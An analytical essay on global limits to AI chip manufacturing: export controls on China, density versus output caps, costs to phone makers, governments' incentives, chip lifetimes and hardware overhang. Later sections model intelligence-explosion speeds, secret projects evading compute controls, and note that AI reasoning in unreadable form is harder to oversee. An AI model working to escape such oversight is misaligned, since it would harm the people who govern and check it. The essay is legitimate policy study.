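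The controls also do little to reduce world production. In March 2026, uncertainty about the rules delayed Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China. According to CNAS, Nvidia then used its share of TSMC's capacity for its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. A restriction on one country's purchases can therefore speed up AI development in another.

### Did the shortage slow Chinese AI?

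Chinese AI companies say chip restrictions have slowed them down. Several of the leading ones have named access to computing power as a main obstacle to competing with American companies. In 2025 American companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, up from five times in 2022 and 2023, according to Rhodium Group.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in spending. Chinese models have been three to fourteen months behind American ones since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure of general ability. It is hard to tell how much of that delay comes from the export controls, because American companies would have had some lead anyway, for reasons such as their larger budgets.

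Chinese developers worked around the chip shortage by improving their algorithms, buying smuggled chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the output of American ones. A worldwide limit would leave fewer places to smuggle chips from or rent them in, and if it slowed the leading models, others would have less progress to copy. An equally severe global shortage might therefore slow AI by more than China's record suggests. But the small gap between Chinese and American models is also evidence that developers can do a lot with limited hardware when they have to.

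### Self-sufficiency and Chinese lithography

The controls gave Chinese plants a strong reason to buy Chinese machines. The five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China grew very quickly in 2023 and early 2024, probably in part because Chinese companies were stocking up before the rules tightened. Since then, those sales have fallen by about 3% a year, while sales by the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36% a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the market, according to Rhodium Group.

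Egan puts the total for China's national chip fund, part of the state's push for self-sufficiency, at close to $100 billion. The 2022 controls accelerated that push, but it was already under way, and China's memory makers had been growing since about 2015.

Chinese chipmakers' progress under restrictions depends on how much their products need advanced lithography. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash storage, lost access to much American equipment in 2022, but by early 2026 it had 13% of the world flash market. It reportedly gets more than half of its machines from Chinese suppliers. Modern flash memory gains capacity mainly by stacking layers, which depends more on good etching and deposition machines than on fine lithography. Chinese toolmakers are relatively strong in etching and deposition. CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, has raised its share of world DRAM capacity from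 10% to over 16% since 2024, though its products are two to three years behind the best.

China has also expanded its production of older chips, which the controls mostly don't cover. Its share of world production of these chips rose from 32% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. Subsidies and demand from Chinese carmakers and other manufacturers explain part of the increase, so the controls can't account for all of it.

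Lithography remains the weakest part of the Chinese supply chain. China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC uses for 7-nanometre chips. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expects limited commercial use. The target is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

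Chinese EUV machines are further away. As of August 2026, China had a prototype that had not made any chips. In October, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing the technology (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). That month, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more, and a weak source can expose only a few wafers an hour. Li estimates that the light source is three to five years from mass production (*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026). Even then, China would have only one component of an EUV machine, which also needs extremely precise mirrors and many other parts.

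### The tightening proposed in December 2026

Most US controls since 2022 have tried to stop China from acquiring better chip-making machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also affect machines that Chinese plants already have. The House and Senate included it in their drafts of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). US allies would have 150 days to match American controls on advanced equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. Anyone servicing equipment in Chinese chip plants would need a licence. The bill exempts foreign-owned plants in China, and its rules would expire after five years.

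The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill's effect on Chinese production would depend mostly on how many servicing licences the government refused. Rhodium Group expects lithography, etching and deposition machines to deteriorate and eventually fail without regular maintenance and spare parts from their makers. SMIC and CXMT depend heavily on foreign machines, so both could lose existing output, while YMTC would be less exposed. China's five new lithography machines a year would replace few of those that broke down.

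## What would a limit cost, and would the governments concerned accept it?

A density limit would also apply to the processors that advanced chip plants make for phones, computers, network equipment and scientific machines. TSMC reports its revenue by market. The 2025 figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, and the 2026 figures from 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

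| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 57% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 30% | 21% |
| Cars | 5% | 4% |
| Connected devices | 5% | 4% |
| Total revenue | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |

"High-performance computing" includes processors for PCs, games consoles and network switches, so these shares overstate AI's part. Phone chips brought in just under $10 billion in both quarters, and nearly all the growth came from high-performance computing.

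Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that plants supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres for the chips of 2025, and that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 400,000 of them. Apple and Qualcomm were among the companies that used the rest. Apple alone spent $24 billion at TSMC that year, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026).

AI's share is rising quickly on the newer lines. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These percentages include the network chips and ordinary processors in AI servers and leave out the 5-nanometre lines, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

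Phones also tend to get new processes first. TSMC has shipped 3-nanometre chips since 2023, at first mainly for phones and PCs. Most AI processors moved to that process only in 2026. A freeze on density would therefore probably constrain phone makers a few years before it constrained most AI developers.

### What other users would lose

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), David Krueger argues that the main thing consumers would lose is AI. One reader replied that medicine, finance, engineering and research all depend on compute, and compared the plan to fighting cholera by cutting off the water supply. This objection goes too far, because Krueger would leave older chips in use, and hospitals and banks managed with such chips ten years ago.

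But Krueger considers only phones and laptops. Scientists use many of the same processors as AI developers. Summit, a US government supercomputer that opened in 2018, got most of its speed from Nvidia's V100s, which AI developers also used. Krueger also suggests that governments could close mines, and mentions Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Quartz from there goes into equipment that makes silicon for every kind of chip, so closing the mines would affect the supply of chips for washing machines as well as data centres.

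A density limit would be gentler than Krueger's plan, but it would hurt phones more than the AI data centres it is meant to restrict. A data centre can make up for less dense chips by using more chips and more electricity, while a phone has a small battery and little room for more silicon. TSMC says its A14 process will use up to 30% less power than its first 2-nanometre process at the same speed. A phone maker that couldn't use A14 would have no easy way to match that saving.

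Phone makers might also lose wafers. Under a density limit with no output limit, AI developers would want more silicon to get the same performance. TSMC already gives them priority because, according to Chiam and colleagues, AI processors sell for more and have driven most of its growth. They expect phone makers to use about 437,000 wafers at 3 nanometres in 2026. If TSMC moved a quarter of those to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors, provided there was enough memory and packaging. Phone makers that can't get 3-nanometre wafers can currently keep old models on sale or move to 2 nanometres. A density limit set at 3 nanometres would rule out moving to 2.

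Slower progress in computing could also lead to deaths. "Poverty kills", as *Slowing Moore's Law* puts it, and so does any delay in economic growth. Branwen expects a limit to work like a minimum price for processing power, which would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap embedded processors most. The essay doesn't estimate how many people would die. The argument is strongest against a halt to all chip progress. Most embedded processors come from older lines that a leading-edge limit wouldn't cover, although their makers would pay more if phone companies moved back to those lines.

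If AI would speed up medical research, any method of slowing AI would also lead to deaths that earlier treatments would have prevented. On the earlier estimate, a density freeze would delay AI by a few weeks for each year it lasted, so both this loss and any gain in safety would be small. Other users would still lose the full benefit of denser chips.

Rules for AI chips alone would avoid most of these costs and might even help other buyers. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for about 9% of the memory bits that customers want in 2026 but over a fifth of the wafers, because it needs more silicon per bit. If memory makers could switch all that capacity to ordinary memory, phone and computer makers would get almost 30% more memory. A freeze on HBM would not release any existing capacity, but it would keep the shortage from getting worse.

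Packaging is a less reliable target than it was in 2025. Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's alternative to TSMC's CoWoS for some AI chips, so a rule would have to describe the packaging method, not just name CoWoS. A limit on AI chips would still affect scientists who use them for simulations, unless the law exempted those scientists.

### Is it like regulating medicines?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would track AI chips without capping their density. Chip plants, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips, and companies that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Critics called even this a "global panopticon", and Scott Alexander answered them on Astral Codex Ten.

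Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares chip regulation to US rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit them, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors can read. Patients and doctors find this very annoying, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and the rules haven't turned the country into a dictatorship. Chips should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent, and that the AI chip industry, now about as regulated as the average US industry, would be among the most tightly regulated 5%.

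This is a good answer to people who object to inspecting factories, but the two medicines, Xanax and Adderall, are under different rules. The Drug Enforcement Administration sets production quotas for Adderall but not for Xanax. Adderall became scarce across the United States in late 2022, though the quotas can't have been the only cause, since the agency said manufacturers had sold only about 70% of what they were allowed that year. Xanax is the better comparison for monitoring chips, and Adderall for limiting their number. A density limit would be more like a cap on the strength of each pill, which would have little effect on people who could take more pills.

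| Part of Alexander's reply | Monitoring AI chips | Density limit |
|---|---|---|
| A few large factories are easy to inspect | Applies | Applies, though inspectors would see more trade secrets |
| Prices would rise only a few percent | Plausible | Doubtful, since AI developers would compete for more wafers |
| Falling chip prices would soon outweigh the increase | Applies | Applies less, because the limit would slow the fall |
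| Nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop | Applies | Applies, but new models would improve more slowly |

The third row can be made more exact. Alexander says the price of a given amount of AI computing falls 30% a year. If denser chips raise performance per dollar by 10–23% a year, AI computing would still get cheaper under a freeze, but by between 14% and 23% a year. That assumes buyers get the whole benefit of density, which overstates the effect of a freeze if the cost per transistor has stopped falling.

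Data centres raise a more serious privacy concern. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, points out that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI, through taps on the optical cables. Only about 0.1% of the permitted computing power would come with any guarantee that users' data isn't stored, and most of that would have only a probabilistic guarantee. A co-author of Plan A replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Alexander's comparison with drug factories doesn't address this objection.

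Ordinary users would lose less privacy under a density limit than under monitoring, because inspectors would examine wafers and would not need to know what anyone did with the chips. However, those users would lose more performance.

### Could the controls themselves cause a catastrophe?

Some critics fear that severe controls on compute could do as much harm as the AI they are supposed to prevent. One critic, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, argues that whoever controlled the world's compute would have enormous power. Political leaders could use it to make their rule permanent, particularly while many democracies are weakening. In the critic's view, the resulting suffering might be worse than extinction. The critic still supports some export controls and customer checks, because milder rules carry less of this danger.

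Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule. They think the current path is much more dangerous, because a private company could build superintelligence with little public oversight and leave one to ten people in control of it. They propose to keep the new authorities' powers narrow, share control among countries and make the system transparent.

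Which danger is greater depends mostly on how likely one company is to gain such power, and neither side has good evidence on that. The type of limit also matters, because officials who allocate chip quotas can reward friends and deny chips to opponents. A density ceiling applies equally to everyone, so it leaves officials less room for favoritism unless they exempt their own armed forces.

### What each government would gain or lose

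Six governments control most of the supply chain, and the two kinds of limit would affect them differently. The table shows the likely effects of freezing density at 2 nanometres, today's leading process, and of freezing the number of advanced wafers.

| Government | Density frozen at 2 nm | Advanced wafer output frozen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia can still use more silicon; Intel can catch up with TSMC | Data-centre growth slows; new US plants need another plant's quota |
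| Taiwan | TSMC gradually loses its technical lead | TSMC stops growing but can charge more |
| Netherlands | ASML sells more of its current machines but fewer next-generation ones | ASML loses most sales of new machines |
| South Korea | Samsung's processor plants can catch up | Samsung can't gain on TSMC; memory makers lose only if the limit covers them |
| Japan | Its start-up Rapidus has a fixed target to aim for | Rapidus needs a quota before it has a record of production |
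| China | SMIC gets time to catch up | SMIC remains small unless the quotas favour it |

A density freeze helps companies that are behind, so China should find it easier to accept than an output freeze. Taiwan should find an output freeze easier to accept, because it protects companies that are ahead. All six governments currently pay companies to expand.

**The United States** is home to Nvidia and much of the industry that makes chip-design software and chip-making machines. It can also stop foreign plants that use American technology from supplying certain customers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for building chip plants. In 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for such plants from 25% to 35%, and the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. TSMC said late that year that it would bring 2-nanometre production to Arizona sooner than planned and was close to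 securing more land there, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC revenue jumps 40.8%, looks to secure more land in Arizona*. Its overseas plants reduce its profit margin, as it told investors in the call transcribed in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

Krueger expects the United States to be the main obstacle, because it is ahead in AI and racing to build superintelligence. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, has called building data centres essential to the US economy. According to an argument on Willison's blog (2026), this construction is based on the assumption that AI companies can sell to almost the whole world. Chip companies also have influence in Washington. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to lobby personally to persuade President Trump to allow sales of H20 chips to China again.

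The US government has been more willing to monitor chips. Astral Codex Ten notes that in January 2026 the administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and describes these rules as a large part of what Plan A would need. But the rules are conditions for selling certain chips to China, so they don't apply to American buyers.

**Taiwan** would have the most to lose from a rollback. A ceiling at 5 nanometres would force TSMC to replace the revenue from its 2- and 3-nanometre processes, which brought in 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Many Taiwanese also see the plants as a "silicon shield", because countries that depend on the island's chips have a reason to protect it. Taiwan gives chip companies a tax credit for 25% of their research spending and restricts TSMC's best processes to the island.

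Taiwan also poses a legal problem, since China claims the island and would object to its joining a treaty as a state. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent for getting around this. Taiwan isn't a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States.

**The Netherlands** can limit density through ASML's lithography machines. Germany matters too, because Zeiss makes the optics. In 2024 the Dutch government announced €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, largely to keep ASML from expanding elsewhere. The government already restricts what ASML may sell to China, but Prime Minister Rob Jetten responded to the MATCH Act by saying that Europe must decide its own economic future. Under a worldwide limit, ASML would lose sales to customers it is now free to supply.

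**South Korea's** main strength is memory. Samsung is TSMC's closest competitor in making processors for other companies, but it had only a mid-single-digit share of the market in late 2025, according to Dataconomy's *TSMC dominates foundry market with 72% share in Q3 2025* (2025). A cap on HBM would have hurt SK Hynix and Samsung badly a few years ago. In 2026 ordinary memory is so expensive that it earns about as much as HBM, or more, so both companies could switch to it with little loss while the shortage lasts. South Korea raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investments from 15% to 20% in 2025.

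**Japan** makes few advanced processors but supplies much of what other plants need, including photoresist, silicon wafers and the machines that coat them. It has promised more than ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by 2030. Much of this goes to Rapidus, which aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027. An output freeze before then could leave the government with an expensive plant that it is not allowed to use.

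### Would China refuse?

*Slowing Moore's Law* gives five reasons to expect China to reject a limit. Branwen based them on China's traits in 2012 and expected many of those traits to change by 2040.

The first is that the Chinese government depends on economic growth and opposes anything that threatens it. Growth is still a priority. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI devices and software agents by 2027. But it has also given up computing power. A month later, regulators reportedly told large internet companies to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China, even though Chinese developers were short of chips. Beijing will accept some loss of growth, but in this case it did so to build up its own chip industry.

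Branwen's second reason is that large, corrupt business interests would defeat any agreement. There has been little chance to test this, because the government subsidises the chip companies and shares their goal.

The essay also says that China sees international agreements as tools of a system that is unfair to it. China's conduct in 2025 only partly fits that view. In July it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai, so it doesn't object to international rules that it helps to write. In October it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that chip-making machines need, then suspended them for a year after a deal with the United States. China acted like a government that wants better terms, and a chip agreement would have to offer them.

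Fourth, Branwen expected China to claim the right to do whatever Western countries had done while developing, as it had with carbon emissions. This prediction has held up worst. In September 2025 China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. The same week, it said it would stop seeking new special treatment as a developing country in world trade talks. It may still feel entitled to catch up in chips, which it could do under a freeze on density but not under a freeze on output.

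The last reason, which Branwen calls speculative, is that East Asian cultures may be more comfortable with robots. China makes more industrial and humanoid robots than the United States, but Chinese authorities warned in a September 2025 safety framework that humans could lose control of AI. Chinese officials evidently have some of the anxiety that Branwen thought they would lack.

Newer objections seem stronger. The critic of the AI Futures Project notes that China is only about eight months behind in AI and leads in batteries, electricity, robots and many other industries. As a rising power, China may not believe it needs an unusually intrusive deal to avoid falling behind. The plan's author agreed that this would weaken China's motive, but thought the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up.

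Plan A would also let each country shut down the other's AI chips. Either government might fear that its rival would use that power in an unrelated dispute, or that an unstable leader would use it by mistake. The country whose economy depended less on AI would lose less from a mutual shutdown and might even start one. The critic adds that the plan has no clear procedure for settling disagreements before they lead to a shutdown. A density limit wouldn't create this vulnerability, although governments would still need a way to settle disputes over measurements and exemptions.

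### What nuclear weapons suggest

Branwen likens the number of countries with leading chip plants to the number with nuclear weapons, processor speed to the power of each weapon, and the number of processors to the number of weapons. Arms control has examples of limits on both power and number. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, which resembles a density limit. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, capped the number of deployed warheads, much as an output limit would cap the number of chips.

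The comparison with nuclear weapons is encouraging in one respect, because they spread much more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Branwen counted eight in 2012, and most people now count nine. Newcomers have also tended to build fairly crude bombs, because the best designs depend on know-how that is hard to write down. Branwen concludes that governments can control the most advanced forms of a technology more easily than older ones. That favours setting a limit just below the best chips rather than at 2005 levels.

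The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the proposal look easier than it is in some respects. Almost every industry wants better chips, whereas few people outside armed forces wanted a bigger bomb. Uranium in large quantities also has only two main uses, weapons and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have countless uses, and no known device can block the dangerous ones without intruding on the rest. This second difference is mostly a problem for monitoring how people use chips. A production limit avoids that problem because it restricts good and bad uses alike.

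The early nuclear arms race is a discouraging precedent. In the late 1940s only the United States had the bomb, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build one within years. They considered an ultimatum and a world authority with sole control over nuclear weapons, but adopted neither, and an arms race followed. The danger was much clearer then than the danger from AI is now. Branwen predicts from this history that no state will ever attack chip plants to delay AI.

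That prediction seems reasonable, but governments that refuse to use force may still negotiate. They agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and nearly every country has since joined. But that agreement came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis had given them an urgent reason to negotiate.

### Paying governments and companies to agree

Buying out the companies that would have to close, as Krueger suggests, would be very expensive. TSMC alone was worth about $2 trillion at the mid-October 2026 share price that 黃 reports. Governments might pay less if they closed only the advanced lines, but they would also have to compensate Samsung, the toolmakers and perhaps the chip designers. A density freeze at 2 nanometres would cost far less, because TSMC could keep using its plants and would mainly need compensation for research it could no longer use and for the lead it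 would gradually lose.

Other governments would need a reason to join. Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, backed by sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, efforts to disrupt a forbidden project. Plan A would give smaller powers a share of the world's computing capacity if they joined. Plan A predicts that, as a result, about ten AI companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. Compute is an attractive offer while chips are scarce, but a strict output limit would leave less of it to share.

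Scher and colleagues say there isn't the political will for their agreement. They judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They think leaders would accept all this if they understood that the alternative carried even a 10% chance of human extinction. Leaders who believed that figure might accept it, but experts disagree widely about the risk.

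The draft therefore proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows. Alexander is similarly patient about Plan A, which stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029 in the plan's scenario. A register of chip plants would suit an early stage, since it would cost phone makers almost nothing and the United States already collects some of the information. A density ceiling would be a poor first step, because phone and computer makers would start paying for it before it had slowed AI much.

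## How long would a limit hold, and what would follow when it ended?

A limit on chip plants controls only new chips, so much depends on how fast the old ones disappear. A simple model covers both:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − share retired) + new production

The table shows the world's stock of AI chips five years after a hypothetical limit starting at the end of 2025, using the growth rates from the earlier comparison of limits. At the start, the stock was equal to about 20 million H100s, including 13 million bought in 2025. Frozen output appears twice because a law could fix either the total performance that plants supply each year or the number of wafers. If it fixed the number of wafers, the chips would keep improving about 1.6-fold a year.

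| Stock after five years, million H100-equivalents | 10% retired yearly | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production stopped | 12 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Output frozen, by performance | 65 | 50 | 39 |
| Output frozen, by wafers | 310 | 270 | 240 |
| Density frozen, output grows | 750–1,370 | 690–1,280 | 640–1,200 |
| No limit | 1,980 | 1,870 | 1,760 |

The retirement rate matters most if production stops. It makes little difference in the last three rows, because most chips there are always fairly new. With performance frozen and 20% of chips retired each year, the stock would level off at 65 million, when yearly retirements equal the 13 million new chips added each year.

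The two bottom rows are probably too high, because by the fifth year AI would need about as many advanced wafers as the whole world used in 2025. The first two years are more believable. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and the model gives 120 million without a limit.

### How long do AI chips last?

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's plan thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would fit a retirement rate of 20% a year, but gave no data.

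Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, which stopped 419 times in 54 days, gives a rough check on how quickly chips fail. Even if each stop had destroyed one of the 16,000 processors, the yearly loss would have been 18%, and many such stops come from software, networks or faults that technicians can repair. The Summit supercomputer, which used V100 chips, ran from 2018 until 2024.

Owners usually replace working chips because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity. If production stopped, there would be no newer chips to buy, so owners would probably run old ones until they failed and use some for spare parts. A loss of 10% a year therefore seems a better guess than 20% for a shutdown, and it would leave 12 million chips after five years.

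### What better software does to a fixed stock

Improvements in software make old chips more useful. If a fifth of the chips disappeared each year, effective compute would still grow as long as software became more than 1.25 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold annual improvement for leading models. If that continued for five years, software would become 6⁵ = 7,776 times as efficient, and the remaining third of the chips could do about 2,500 times as much as the full stock did at the start.

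The next table shows how many operations a training run that needs 10²⁶ today would need in five years. The lowest rate comes from Patel and Han's experiment on small models, the next from Scher and colleagues, and the third from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025).

| Software gain per year | Gain over five years | Operations needed | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
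| 1.9× | 25× | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3 years |
| 3× | 243× | 4 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 3.5× | 525× | 2 × 10²³ | 8 weeks |
| 6× | 7,776× | 1.3 × 10²² | 4 days |

The last row is about half of what Pluralis's volunteers managed over the internet.

Software probably wouldn't improve sixfold a year for five years on a shrinking stock of chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, cutting research compute to a third with the same research labour would slow software progress to about 60% of its former pace, so a sixfold yearly gain would become threefold. AI systems that do research could offset some of the slowdown by adding labour.

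*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies a much stronger link. It models AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. This requires software progress to slow along with hardware, and taken literally it means that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. The paper tests part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the time horizon rises with training compute in the same way in both. This is evidence about how compute affects the performance of a given algorithm, but it provides little evidence about how many new algorithms researchers would find without more compute, which is what matters here.

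### Why the rules would have to reach smaller machines

As software improves, developers can train more capable AI without crossing a fixed computing threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposals that ban training runs above a set size, from 10²⁴ operations in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two loosest. If software became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to lower the strictest cap to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years to keep it equally strict. A single H100 could perform that many operations in four months. The same proposal's allowance of 16 unsupervised H100s would have to shrink to a fifteenth of one H100, or about a fifth of an RTX 4090 gaming card.

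Regulators would then be dealing with computers that millions of people own and that are hard to detect from outside, since a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that once university-grade hardware can train dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful countries can work, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. He thinks some cheap measures could slow this down, but stopping it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower overall economic growth. He expects the problem to become pressing within a few decades, though at the rates in the table it could come much sooner.

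A limit on the plants would help somewhat, because old chips would still break and better ones would not replace them. But it can't stop algorithms from improving, which reduces the compute needed for advanced AI. *How to Catch a GPU* mentions research bans as a possible way to slow that reduction, but leaves the analysis to others.

### Could scarce compute buy 15 to 30 years?

The largest estimate of delay is 15 to 30 years, for Plan A*, which would restrict compute but not research on algorithms. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, suggested it without giving a calculation, but it is possible to work out what would have to be true for the estimate to hold.

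In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, four years after the plan's publication. Effective compute has been growing about thirtyfold a year, so suppose superintelligence needs 30⁴, or 810,000, times as much as there was in 2026. Then:

years needed = 4 × ln 30 / ln (yearly growth under the limit)

| Situation | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay |
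|---|---|---|
| Density frozen | 24–27× | 6 weeks to 3 months |
| Compute flat, software gains 6× | 6× | 4 years |
| Compute flat, software gains 3× | 3× | 8 years |
| Compute flat, software gains 2× | 2× | 16 years |
| Compute flat, software gains 1.5× | 1.5× | 30 years |

So the contributor's range follows if compute stops growing and software progress drops to between 1.5-fold and twofold a year. That rate is far below the estimates for leading models, but it isn't absurd, since Patel and Han found 1.9-fold at small scale. But freezing the number of wafers wouldn't keep compute flat, as the stock model shows. Governments would have to freeze total performance or stop production. The calculation also leaves out AI speeding up its own research, which would shorten all these delays.

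Unless the plants are gone, a delay of decades also requires governments to keep cooperating. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 37% chance of lasting 15 years intact and a 14% chance of lasting 30. A plant limit might be more or less durable than Plan A, and the precedents from arms control are mixed. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties held for a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

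### The hardware overhang

If a limit collapses, the danger depends partly on how large a hardware overhang has built up. A hardware overhang is the gap between the compute that exists and the compute AI developers are using. Developers could close that gap very suddenly once nobody restrained them.

Tom Davidson raises this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan restrains software from about 2030 but lets the stock of compute grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. He uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times as fast as it would have without the plan. If it broke down in 2040,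 the explosion would run about 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could be over within a day.

I would not put much weight on the figure of 600, and neither should a government, because it comes from extending one rule of thumb across a factor of 10,000, and some experiments take time no matter how many chips there are.

 

The rule is more useful over shorter distances. Applied to the stock table at 20% retirement, it gives these speeds after five years, compared with an explosion at the start:

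| What governments restrained | Growth in stock | Speed of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Training only, plants unrestricted | 93× | 24× |
| Density | 35–64× | 12–18× |
| Output, by wafers | 14× | 6× |
| Output, by performance | 2.5× | 2× |
| All production | 0.33× | 0.5× |

The overhang objection is therefore strong against a pause on training that leaves the plants running, and nearly as strong against a density limit. It doesn't apply to a halt in production, because the number of chips would then fall every year.

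Knowledge accumulates under any of these limits. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms, and a developer could use them all as soon as the limit ended. Chip designers could also design new processors without making them, and if a density freeze allowed research, TSMC might have several finished manufacturing processes ready to use.

Davidson leans towards banning new compute and new plants at first, and letting AI advance slowly through software, partly because this choice is easier to reverse. Governments can build more chips later, but to reverse a boom they would have to destroy data centres and plants worth enormous sums. He admits two drawbacks. Software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in a form people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

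### How quickly could the plants come back?

If governments closed the plants for five years but kept them in working order, the stock would fall from 20 million to 6.6 million H100-equivalents. Once the plants were supplying 13 million a year again, the stock would pass 20 million in the second year. A lasting delay therefore depends on how hard the plants are to restore.

| What the limit did | What has to happen afterwards | Rough time |
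|---|---|---|
| Capped output at working plants | Fill idle lines, then ship finished chips | 4 months |
| Capped output and stopped expansion | Build new plants | 2–4 years |
| Froze density and stopped research | Develop a process, build capacity, raise volume | 5–7 years |
| Destroyed plants and machines, dispersed teams | Rebuild the whole supply chain | 10–20 years |

The first three times are based on the industry's ordinary pace. There seems to be no good precedent for mothballing a leading plant, but its machines would deteriorate without maintenance, and its engineers would find other jobs.

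The last figure is a guess by a reader in the AI Futures Project discussion, who proposed destroying many existing chips, the plants, the EUV machines and the equipment that makes those machines. It includes the time to train leading AI again. Scher and colleagues also suggest a decade or more. China's experience makes this plausible, since after seven years of equipment controls it had an EUV prototype that had not made any chips. But people who had built the machines before would probably work faster than first-time builders, and a government in a race would spend as much as it needed to.

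### Would a secret project gain more?

One of Plan A's authors replied that the reader's proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make secret projects more dangerous, because hidden chips give a greater advantage when legal ones are scarce. The author imagined a secret project with 100,000 AI chips in a world that had dismantled its chip plants. By 2040, the project's algorithms could have become 10 to 100 times as efficient, and it might be a few years from automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating.

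The reader replied that such a project would run out of working chips. If 20% of the chips failed each year, 11,000 of the 100,000 would still work after ten years. With the gain in software, the project's effective compute would then be between 1 and 11 times what it was at the start. If 10% failed each year, 35,000 would still work, and effective compute would be 3.5 to 35 times its starting level. The project could do better still by storing spare chips unused.

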